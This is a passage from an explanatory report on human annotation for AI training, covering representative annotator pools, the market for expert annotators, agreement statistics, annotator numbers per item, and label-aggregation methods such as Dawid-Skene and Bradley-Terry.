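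The PRISM experiment most useful to anyone hiring annotators tested how well one group's favourite model would suit everyone else. Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 10 to 100 people from the matched samples, and other groups of 100 that were all male, all white or all 45 and older. Each group's choice was the model it rated highest on average. Large representative groups mostly chose better for the population than small ones, and groups of one kind tended to choose worse for people outside them. In the American sample, however, groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups did. A team that checked only the average would therefore have preferred the all-white groups, even though their choices were worse for non-white people.

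Even the best pool of annotators can't find a model that everyone prefers. The most popular model among the Americans had only a 45% chance of being a given person's favourite when it appeared with up to three others.

### Using a survey in place of annotators

Recruiting annotators in dozens of countries is difficult, and crowdwork sites have few members in many of them. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started instead from the Integrated Values Survey, whose interviewers had already asked 156,658 people in 92 countries about their values. The survey's samples are nationally representative, which is not true of any preference dataset of that breadth.

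Survey answers are short and fixed, so the team had to turn them into preference comparisons. They kept questions about what people ought to do, such as how to weigh family against leisure, and dropped those about personal habits or how the world is, which left 41 of 59 groups of questions. For each respondent and each group, a language model received the person's answers and demographic profile and wrote a realistic request with two responses, one that fitted the person's answers and one that took a different view. A model then expanded the responses to the usual length of a chatbot's reply. The first release contains about 500,000 comparisons, based on 100 people in each of 20 countries, and the same method could cover all 92 countries.

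The survey behind PLURAL has representative samples, but a language model inferred the preferences from the survey answers. If a respondent in Brazil told an interviewer that family matters more to her than leisure, PLURAL might record her as preferring a response that advises cancelling a holiday to look after a parent. She never saw that response, and she might have found it preachy.

The generated comparisons keep some of the original information. In a test with five countries, a simple classifier identified a respondent's country 89.4% of the time from the survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the generated comparisons, where guessing would give 20%. Agarwal and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on one country's comparisons at a time. After training, the distance between the model's answers and that country's profile in GLOBE, a separate study of cultural values, fell by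 between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). GLOBE is an imperfect measure of a whole country's values because it surveyed middle managers.

People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared responses without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the retrained model to the original 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil, 58%, could have been chance. They preferred it 57% of the time to a model trained on Community Alignment, which recruited its annotators directly, but that result could also have been chance. The prompts were the 36 on which automated scores for the two models differed most, so the gap on everyday requests is probably smaller.

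The evaluators judged which response was more typical of values in their country. This question was sensible given that they were mostly young and male, but a response that caricatured those values could do well on it, and the answers don't show which response people would want for themselves. The retrained models also kept only about 18% of the variation between countries found in the real profiles.

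PLURAL reproduces whatever respondents said, including the views that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women. Agarwal and colleagues let others decide what to do with those answers.

### The market for expert annotators

Demand for professional judgement has created a large and volatile market. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026. That averages at least $133 each. Less than a year earlier, the company said it was paying a similar number of people over $1.5 million a day. The increase could reflect higher rates, longer hours or both. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion and its competitor Surge AI at $25 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

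Advertised rates for experts can be very high, but they vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, and Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) describes rates of $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, lists median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance in December 2026 that range from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at Surge AI. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work people get.

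Projects can end with little warning. In November 2025 Mercor cancelled a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Contractors had expected it to last until the end of the year. Mercor then offered them a project that some described as the same work, at $16 an hour instead of $21. The company called the information "inaccurate" but would not specify what was wrong, and said it tells contractors the work is temporary. Part of the job was comparing models' outputs, so Mercor, which is known for its experts, was also paying modest wages for ordinary preference comparisons.

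Annotation firms can also go out of business. Sama, which had worked for Meta and OpenAI, was liquidating its assets in November 2026 and blamed lawsuits, according to a letter to creditors reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

Contractors often know very little about what their work is for. Those at Mercor have told journalists that their contracts forbid them to describe projects in any detail, and that managers refer to the customer only as "the client". They have also described software that records their activity and can lead to pay deductions. Some said they switched it off and worked unpaid because they feared exceeding the time allowed for a task.

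### How working conditions affect the labels

Many of these practices raise questions of fairness whether or not they affect the data. A pay cut for the same work is bad for the annotator even if the labels stay as good. Kirk and colleagues point out more broadly that the people whose feedback makes RLHF work rarely share in the profits.

Such conditions may also make labels worse. Someone racing a timer may skip facts they would otherwise check, and someone who doesn't know what a system is for can't easily imagine its users. In 2023 a contract worker for the data firm Appen warned the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous", according to the same Slashdot summary. The worker knew the job, but their testimony doesn't measure how much these conditions affect labels. A good test would randomly assign annotators to different deadlines or rates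 of pay and compare the quality of their labels.

More direct evidence of individual annotators giving bad labels comes from Cox (2026), who interviewed a contractor for several AI companies in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The contractor sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst, but doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others were rating the same prompts. If each item had only one annotator and one annotator in a hundred always picked the worse of two responses, about 1% of the labels would be wrong. That is small compared with the disagreements Jha found among annotators who were presumably trying, but one such annotator would be a much more serious problem in a project with only a handful of experts.

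Annotators' own use of AI may be a bigger problem. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one admitted to using it, saying they "just needed a little boost". Another said they saw it "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the three, says it prohibits the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches. Cox does not estimate how much of the work AI does, and dismissals are a poor guide because they include only the people who were caught.

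When annotators submit a chatbot's answers as their own, the developer gets a model's output instead of the human judgement it paid for. If the chatbot is wrong about ibuprofen, for example, the label will probably contain the same error, and a model trained on it will learn the error as though a person had endorsed it.

Annotators' use of AI is difficult to detect. One set of instructions that Cox obtained tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not to use AI-detection tools, because they are unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive words, certain punctuation and unusually fast completion. The instructions also tell them not to explain their suspicions to the annotator, since this would make AI use easier to hide. These methods work much better for written critiques and rubrics than for preference comparisons, because a click on one of two responses has no style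 to examine. Comparing annotators with one another may not help, because two people who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree.

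## Measuring agreement and deciding how many annotators to ask

When two or more annotators label the same items, developers can measure raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It is easy to calculate, but people can match by luck. Two annotators who toss coins to decide whether messages are safe or dangerous will agree about half the time, and two who call everything safe without reading will agree every time.

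Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each answer. If both call half the messages dangerous, by chance they would both say "dangerous" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of messages and both say "safe" on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

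Cohen's kappa works only for two annotators who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, even if some labels are missing:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. Every mismatch between categories usually counts as 1, but for ratings researchers can use the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Alpha estimates the agreement expected by chance from everyone's pooled labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's labels separately. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, prefer the pooled approach for testing whether other people would reproduce the labels, though they find the choice rarely makes much difference.

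Researchers have no agreed threshold for a good score. Krippendorff's convention is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. Medical researchers often use Landis and Koch's more lenient scale, which describes scores between 0.4 and 0.6 as "moderate" and between 0.6 and 0.8 as "substantial". Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only values above 0.8 ensured reasonable quality, but they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose and call the choice "little more than a black art". The curiosity labels of Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, which reached 0.63 after training and weekly discussions, would fail Krippendorff's rule. That seems too strict for a quality on which thoughtful people can differ.

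### When 90% agreement scores worse than 80%

Suppose two annotators label each message in two sets of 100 as safe or dangerous. The balanced set contains similar numbers of each, and the lopsided set is mostly safe.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say dangerous | 40 | 5 |
| Both say safe | 40 | 85 |
| Only annotator A says dangerous | 10 | 5 |
| Only annotator B says dangerous | 10 | 5 |
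| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In the lopsided set, each annotator calls 90 messages safe and 10 dangerous, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

Alpha is almost the same as kappa here, at 0.60 for the balanced set and 0.45 for the lopsided one.

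Kappa is lower for the lopsided set because annotators are likely to agree by chance that a message is safe when nearly all of them are. Annotator B agreed with 5 of the 10 messages that annotator A called dangerous in that set, and with 40 of 50 in the balanced set. Artstein and Poesio show that when one category is rare, kappa is close to the share of these rare labels on which the annotators agree. They consider the low score justified because reliable annotators should be able to tell the categories apart, although some statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Artstein and Poesio are surely right about a filter meant to catch dangerous messages.

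Kappa is less informative when almost every item gets the same answer. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports two sets of ratings for the form of summaries. The two ratings were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. The ratings varied so little that a few mismatches were enough to make kappa negative.

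Other statistics can reverse the ranking of the two sets. Gwet's AC1, which uses a different estimate of chance agreement, gives 0.60 for the balanced set and 0.88 for the lopsided one. The scores are also imprecise because they are based on only 100 messages. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.44 to 0.76 for the balanced set and from about 0.16 to 0.73 for the lopsided one. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, considers such intervals essential. Publishing the four counts would help even more, because readers could see that the annotators had trouble with the dangerous messages.

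### Why agreement does not prove that labels are right

If two annotators without medical training judge the ibuprofen reply by its confident tone, they may agree perfectly that it is safe and both be wrong. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out that annotators can also share a flawed assumption or misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. According to James, tight deadlines may also raise agreement because they encourage superficial judgements.

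Krippendorff argues that agreement shows other people would reproduce the labels only if annotators work independently, from written instructions that researchers fix in advance. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues held weekly discussions, which break this rule but may well have improved the labels. Experts who have collaborated for years can cause a similar problem, since their agreement may come from knowing what the study is for.

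Developers need evidence from outside the annotator pool, such as a drug-interaction reference, to check whether labels are correct. Low agreement is still a useful warning, because when two people give incompatible answers to a factual question, at least one must be wrong.

### Why annotators disagree

A low score does not show what went wrong. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers, and concluded that problems which look alike in the labels often need different remedies. Five common causes are:

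| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator overlooks the word "not" | Ask again or check the work |
| Unclear guidelines | In "Berlin decided", Berlin could count as a place or an organisation | Add a rule |
| Ambiguous item | A post uses a slur that its targets have reclaimed, and nothing shows who wrote it | Supply the context or accept more than one answer |
| Missing expertise | An annotator does not know that ibuprofen is risky with an anticoagulant | Ask someone who knows |
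| Differing values | Annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should recommend doses at all | Record the range of views or decide whose view counts |

The Berlin and slur examples come from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026). Both can split annotators evenly, but adding one sentence to the guidelines would settle the label for the Berlin example and wouldn't help with the slur.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate some of these causes. If answers are numbers, such as 1 for dangerous and 0 for safe, their basic model is

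label = true value + item difficulty + annotator's tendency + momentary noise.

Item difficulty affects everyone who sees the item. An annotator's tendency is stable and can come from expertise, strictness or ideology. Momentary noise includes the effects of tiredness and distraction. Only the noise changes when the same person judges the same item again, so repeat ratings help to isolate it. Someone who changes their answers on all sorts of items is probably being careless, while an item on which many people change their answers is probably ambiguous.

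Annotators can disagree with their own earlier judgements. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. Experts were also inconsistent in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), where they marked errors in 90 descriptions of video clips and later marked them again. On the Italian descriptions, kappa between the first and second attempts was 0.66 for awkward English phrasing but only 0.19 for missing names. The lower figure is imprecise because there were only 26 instances of a missing name. Still, a team that saw a kappa of 0.19 between two different experts might easily have attributed it to a difference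 of opinion.

How consistently people repeat their own ratings gives a rough ceiling for how well they can agree with each other. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.788 between people's scores and their own scores five months later, compared with about 0.67 between different people. Much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement between annotators was therefore ordinary inconsistency. Repeat ratings can mislead if people remember their first answer or have changed their minds for good reasons.

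Repeat ratings also can't separate missing expertise from differing values, because both produce stable answers. Annotators' explanations can show which one is behind a label. An annotator who calls the ibuprofen reply safe because "it's a common painkiller" may change the label after learning about the bleeding risk. One who calls it safe because adults should be free to ask a chatbot about doses probably won't, because that view doesn't depend on a missing fact.

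For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. In a second round, they judged whether their own and other people's explanations made sense. Someone who rejects their own earlier reasoning has probably found a mistake, and many apparent differences of interpretation turned out to involve errors. But annotators also stood by answers that everyone else rejected, which was common for "neutral". It is hard to say whether such a label is a mistake or a legitimate minority reading.

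The annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, classified the reasons for their own disagreements. They had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and treated different answers as matching if they considered them equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were over how to interpret a comment. The original 34% clearly understated agreement, though 72% could overstate it, because people may be too generous when they assess a colleague's answer.

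### More items or more annotators

A project that can collect 1,000 ratings could get one rating for each of 1,000 items, or 100 ratings for each of ten. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares this choice to judging a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals. The second approach reveals more about each dish.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used a simulator to find the best split for a test that compares two models. It adapts an earlier one by Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, which handled numerical ratings, to answers in categories. It works as follows:

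1. Estimate from a real dataset how people's answers vary within and between items.
2. For each simulated item, draw the probability of each answer, such as 90% "dangerous" and 10% "safe".
3. Draw several human answers from those probabilities, and the same number of answers from model A. Model A therefore imitates the population perfectly.
4. Mix random noise into the probabilities and draw model B's answers from the result, so that model B is worse by design.
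5. Score both models against the human answers and record the difference.
6. Repeat this many times, and compare the differences with those from a version in which the two models are equally good.

The test can reliably distinguish A from B if equally good models would rarely produce a difference this large (a p-value of 0.05 or less). Pandita and colleagues tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 annotators per item.

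They fitted the simulator to five sets of labels. Toxicity contains 107,620 social media comments with ratings from 17,280 people. D3code has 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The third set was DICES, a chatbot safety dataset by Aroyo and colleagues. The last two were the answers to two questions about 2,000 tweets on jobs, with one set for each question.

They scored the models with four metrics. Accuracy measures whether the model's most common answer matches the humans' most common answer. Total variation adds up the differences, for each answer, between the share of humans and the share of model responses that gave it. "Wins" counts the items on which one model has the smaller total variation. KL divergence also compares the shares, with a large penalty if the model rarely gives an answer that people often give.

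The table shows the smallest budget that was enough for two of these metrics when noise made up 30% of model B's probabilities.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
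| Jobs, question 3 | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

Pandita and colleagues report that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for every dataset on at least one metric. The smallest sufficient number of ratings nearly always involved more than ten annotators per item, but for accuracy, one or two per item were usually best.

For example, suppose 90% of people would call a message dangerous, and model A also gives that label 90% of the time. If the noise produces "dangerous" 20% of the time, model B gives that label with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. With one human answer and one answer from each model, A matches the human 82% of the time and B 65%. With 100 human answers and 100 from each model, the most common answer in all three sets is almost certain to be "dangerous", so accuracy no longer distinguishes A from B. Extra annotators can still help on more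 evenly divided items, but each item yields only a match or a mismatch, so ten items give only ten such results.

The 100 answers are still useful when the metric is total variation. Model A's share of "dangerous" answers will typically differ from the humans' share by about 3 percentage points, and model B's by about 21. One answer per item can't show this difference in shares, so more annotators help when a metric uses the whole distribution. They also help a team that wants soft labels, which record how many annotators gave each answer.

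Question 3 of the jobs data is an exception for accuracy, probably because it has twelve possible answers and one person's choice is a poor guide to the most common answer. Simulations with made-up, uneven categories fit this explanation. The best number of annotators for accuracy rose from 1 annotator with two categories to 10 with five categories and 80 with twelve.

Korn and Welty conclude that the usual three to five annotators per item are often too few. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) find in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten are not enough for many common metrics. These warnings apply mainly to teams that care about the range of opinion. A benchmark of factual medical questions might do better with many more questions and one pharmacist per question, plus a second pharmacist on a subset to measure agreement.

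The very large numbers of annotators per item need some caution. With 1,000 ratings and 120 per item, the Toxicity test would have only about eight comments, and the best result for question 3 of the jobs data came from a single tweet. That can work in a simulator where model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. Real models often fail on particular kinds of item, such as polite questions about dangerous drug combinations, and a test of eight comments would probably miss those failures. The best number also depends on the statistical method, since at the same budgets the confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight annotators per item. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of noise or check the results by collecting new data.

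### Tracking each annotator across items

The simulator also treats every rating as independent, as if a new person supplied each one. In practice, annotators label many items, and a strict annotator is likely to be strict on all of them. If strictness varies between people with variance v, it adds v/K to the variance of K people's average rating. This amount stays the same however many items they label, so reducing it requires more annotators.

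Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real ratings. For DICES, where everyone rated every conversation, they drew a set of conversations and one set of people to cover them all. They compared this with drawing people separately for each conversation, which discards information about who is strict. For Toxicity, where the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, they resampled whole batches, then comments and people within each batch.

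Tracking annotators raised the number of annotators or ratings needed. On DICES, with the average difference between human and model answer shares as the metric, the best number of annotators per conversation rose from 40 to 100, while the budget stayed at 1,000 ratings. On Toxicity, the best number for the same metric rose from 9 to 20, and the budget rose from 500 to 1,000 ratings. For accuracy on Toxicity, the budget rose from 500 to 2,500. These increases are approximate because the researchers tested only a few budgets and, above ten annotators, only multiples of 20. The best number for DICES could be higher than 100, since that was the most they tried.

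The effect was greater when the two models were more alike. When 20% of model B's answers were randomly changed instead of 30%, the DICES budget for the same metric rose from 1,000 to 2,500 ratings. For accuracy, 25,000 ratings were enough without tracking annotators, but 50,000 were not enough with tracking.

Few public datasets identify which annotator gave each rating, so most teams can't run this analysis on existing data. A small pilot may not help much either. When the researchers cut DICES from 123 annotators to 5, the results looked more like those for Toxicity, where fewer annotators per item had seemed sufficient. They suspect the small number of people in both datasets explains the similarity. A team can't learn how much a sixth person would differ by resampling the same five, so if it plans its budget from such a pilot, it may hire too few annotators.

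## Combining several annotators' answers into one

Most training methods and benchmarks need a single label for each item, so developers have to merge the answers of annotators who disagree. The simplest rule is majority vote, which takes the most common answer. Suppose three annotators label messages as safe or dangerous, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

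0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Voting roughly halves the error rate here, from 20% to about 10%. On a two-way question, adding annotators keeps making the majority answer more accurate as long as each annotator is right more than half the time. At 60% accuracy each, three annotators reach 65% and eleven reach 75%. If each is right less than half the time, adding annotators makes the majority less accurate. Three annotators who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time. This would happen with laypeople who mostly believe, wrongly, that ibuprofen is safe to take with an anticoagulant.

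The annotators' independence matters just as much. If all three paste the message into the same chatbot, their majority answer is only as accurate as the chatbot's.

A majority can also do worse than its best member. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) covers six datasets for which experts had confirmed the answers. On five of them, the majority was more accurate than the average annotator, for instance by 81% to 66% on photographs of lookalike animals. On the sixth, music clips sorted by genre, the average annotator was right 73% of the time and the majority 70%. Some people labelled far more clips than others, so a few busy but inaccurate annotators may have outvoted better ones.

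### Weighting votes by accuracy

Developers who know how accurate each annotator is can give the better ones more weight. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time calls a message dangerous, and two who are right 60% of the time call it safe. If the message is dangerous, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is safe, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. When safe and dangerous messages are equally common, the odds that this one is dangerous are therefore

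(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 9 × (2/3)² = 4.

Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time labels a message "dangerous", and two who are right 60% of the time label it "safe". If their errors are independent and half of all messages are dangerous, the probability that this one is dangerous is 80%, although the majority says "safe". It would take six of the 60% annotators, all saying "safe", to outweigh the 90% annotator. If only 10% of messages are dangerous, the probability with the original three annotators drops to 31%.

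Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the annotators' mistakes are independent. If the two 60% annotators always give the same answer because they use the same chatbot, their votes should count as only one. The odds become 9 × 2/3 = 6, and the probability rises to 0.86. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 0.84.

Correlation between annotators' mistakes can reverse the combined label. Suppose six annotators, each right 60% of the time, all say "safe". If their mistakes are independent, the probability of danger is 0.44 and the label is "safe". If all six copied one chatbot, the probability is 0.86, and a developer who assumed independence would let through a message that is probably dangerous.

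Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that this can happen even when the developer knows every annotator's exact accuracy. They also built a method that estimates which annotators tend to err together, and tested it with six AI models as the annotators. The method was right about whether a passage answered a question 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. The figures for whether a summary was correct were 68% and 61%. Language models share much of their training data, so the gain might be smaller with people.

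We can't safely assume that annotators' mistakes are independent. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) points out that independence requires errors to come from slips or inattention, not from biases connected to the content. If annotators shared a tendency to trust confident replies, for example, their errors would not be independent.

### The Dawid-Skene model

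Developers seldom know their annotators' accuracy in advance. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate it without known answers. They wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded ones, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each answer for each true label. The model can therefore represent an annotator who recognises nearly all dangerous messages but also calls many safe ones dangerous.

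Write T(i, k) for the probability that item i has true label k, e(j, k, l) for the chance that annotator j answers l when the truth is k, and p(k) for the share of items with true label k. The procedure is:

1. Start with the votes. Set T(i, k) to the share of item i's annotators who answered k.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate the error rates. e(j, k, l) is the sum of T(i, k) over the items that j labelled l, divided by the sum of T(i, k) over all the items that j labelled. p(k) is the average of T(i, k) over all items.
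3. Treat the error rates as correct and re-estimate the labels. For each k, multiply p(k) by e(j, k, j's answer) for every annotator j who labelled the item, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives the new T(i, k).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this expectation-maximisation. Step 3 is the same calculation as in the example above, but with estimated error rates instead of known ones. For step 2, suppose an annotator labelled three messages whose current probabilities of being dangerous are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and called only the first two dangerous. The expected number of dangerous messages is 1 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 2. The two messages the annotator called dangerous contribute 1 + 2/3 of that total, so the annotator's estimated chance of recognising a dangerous message is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83.

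The method works without known answers because more accurate annotators agree with others more often. If safe and dangerous messages are equally common, the 90% annotator agrees with each 60% annotator on 58% of messages, while the two 60% annotators agree with each other on only 52%. If each person is equally accurate on both kinds of message and better than chance, the only accuracies that fit these figures are 90%, 60% and 60%. But the difference between 58% and 52% is small enough that chance could easily reverse it in a sample of 100 messages.

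The method fails when annotators copy from the same source. If the two 60% annotators both take their answers from one chatbot, they agree on every message, and the best-fitting accuracies are 100% for each of them and 58% for the 90% annotator. The developer would then overrule the one good annotator with complete confidence. Answers secretly copied from AI therefore do much more damage than the same number of random clicks.

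Among later models, GLAD (2009) also estimates the difficulty of each item, and MACE (2013) treats each answer as either the truth or spam. Others simplify the confusion matrix, which has K × (K − 1) free entries per annotator for K categories. That is 2 entries for two categories, such as safe and dangerous, but 132 for twelve. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) describes how estimating so many entries can cause overfitting, and shares error rates across annotators. On rating scales, Dawid-Skene also ignores the order of the categories, so it treats mistaking a 4 for a 3, a 5 or a 1 as unrelated errors, although the first two are both off by one point. *AGORA* (2026) finds that a model that uses the order needs fewer items for the same accuracy.

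### When the elaborate methods help

Wullschleger and colleagues compared several methods on their six datasets. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of each category's items that a method finds with how often it is right when it names that category. A perfect score is 1. The single-weight method weights each annotator's vote by how often they agree with the consensus.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Annotators' accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority vote | Single weight per annotator | Dawid-Skene |
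|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4 | 73% ± 24 | 0.694 | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| Lookalike animals | 5 | 66% ± 15 | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Film review sentiment | 6 | 77% ± 17 | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.915 |
| Whether one text implies another | 10 | 84% ± 12 | 0.917 | 0.921 | 0.929 |
| Everyday photographs, many labels | 51 | 95% ± 6 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Everyday photographs, few labels | 3 | 82% ± 6 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

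Dawid-Skene helped most where annotators differed most in accuracy. It gained nearly 8 points on music and nothing on the photographs, where annotators were about equally accurate. With 51 labels per photograph, majority vote already made almost no errors. The gain on text implication could be due to chance. These results fit the earlier studies that *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites, in which majority vote did better than Dawid-Skene with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators.

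A full confusion matrix is worth estimating when annotators make characteristic mistakes and label enough items to reveal them. The annotators of the animal photographs labelled about 2,600 each, and Dawid-Skene clearly beat the single weight. The music annotators averaged 67 clips each, far too few to estimate 90 error rates, which probably explains why the single weight did better there.

Wullschleger and colleagues also tested versions that add item difficulty. These were the most consistent across the datasets, but their lead over the next-best method was small. When they replaced the labels of some annotators in the animal dataset with random ones, the elaborate methods' advantage over majority vote grew with the number of random annotators. A team that expects a lot of spam therefore has more reason to use the elaborate methods.

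Better labels do not always produce a better model. Image classifiers trained on Dawid-Skene labels scored higher than those trained on majority labels on the lookalike animals (0.819 against 0.798), but lower on the photographs with few labels (0.905 against 0.914).

The probabilities that come with the labels are less reliable than the labels themselves. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) checked 39 human-labelled datasets in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*. Majority vote was underconfident, with an average gap of 12.0 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. For example, if three annotators who are each right 80% of the time split two to one, the vote share is 67%, although the majority is right 80% of the time. Dawid-Skene was overconfident, with an average gap of 13.6 points, which would be expected if it counts shared mistakes as independent evidence. The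 0.8 in the worked example might therefore be well above the true probability if a developer had estimated the error rates with Dawid-Skene.

### Test questions and expert adjudication

A developer who knows the answers to some items can mix them in with the rest and count each annotator's mistakes on them. According to *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026), this gives the same weighted vote that Dawid-Skene approximates without known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the two approaches, using 400 human-labelled items to start a Dawid-Skene estimate for two AI classifiers. Known answers help when there are only two annotators, because their agreement rate alone can't determine both accuracies.

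Known answers can also correct overconfident probabilities. Singer and colleagues raised each probability to a power fitted on items with known answers, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. A power of one half, for example, would turn odds of 4 to 1 into 2 to 1, and so a probability of 0.8 into 0.67. The correction cut Dawid-Skene's average gap from 13.6 points to 5.9.

A short test gives only a rough estimate of one person's accuracy. Someone who gets 18 of 20 questions right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Over that range, the probability in the worked example goes from 51% to 93%. Test questions are also often clear-cut, because those are the ones with undisputed answers, so test scores may overstate how well people do on difficult items.

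In expert adjudication, a more qualified person settles the items on which annotators disagree. The three independent 80% annotators from the earlier example disagree on 48% of the messages and are all wrong on 0.8%. If a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time decides every disputed message, the final error rate is 0.8% + 0.05 × 48% = 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for majority vote. The pharmacist has to read nearly half the messages, though. Sending on only those with a Dawid-Skene probability near one half reduces this work.

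Adjudication can't catch mistakes that every annotator makes, because the expert sees only the items they disagree on. If laypeople tend to trust polite messages, many more than 0.8% of the labels may be unanimous and wrong. The pharmacist should also check a random sample of the messages on which everyone agreed.

### Turning comparisons into scores

With preference comparisons, developers usually want a score for each response or model, even though annotators have compared only some of the pairs. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each item a score s, and the chance that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference:

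P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, so the gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. Gaps add up, so if B also beats C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 2.2, and A should beat C 90% of the time even if nobody has compared them. To fit the model, a computer adjusts the scores until each item's expected number of wins matches its actual number. Leaderboards often rescale the scores so that 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, which makes a 75% preference worth about 191 points.

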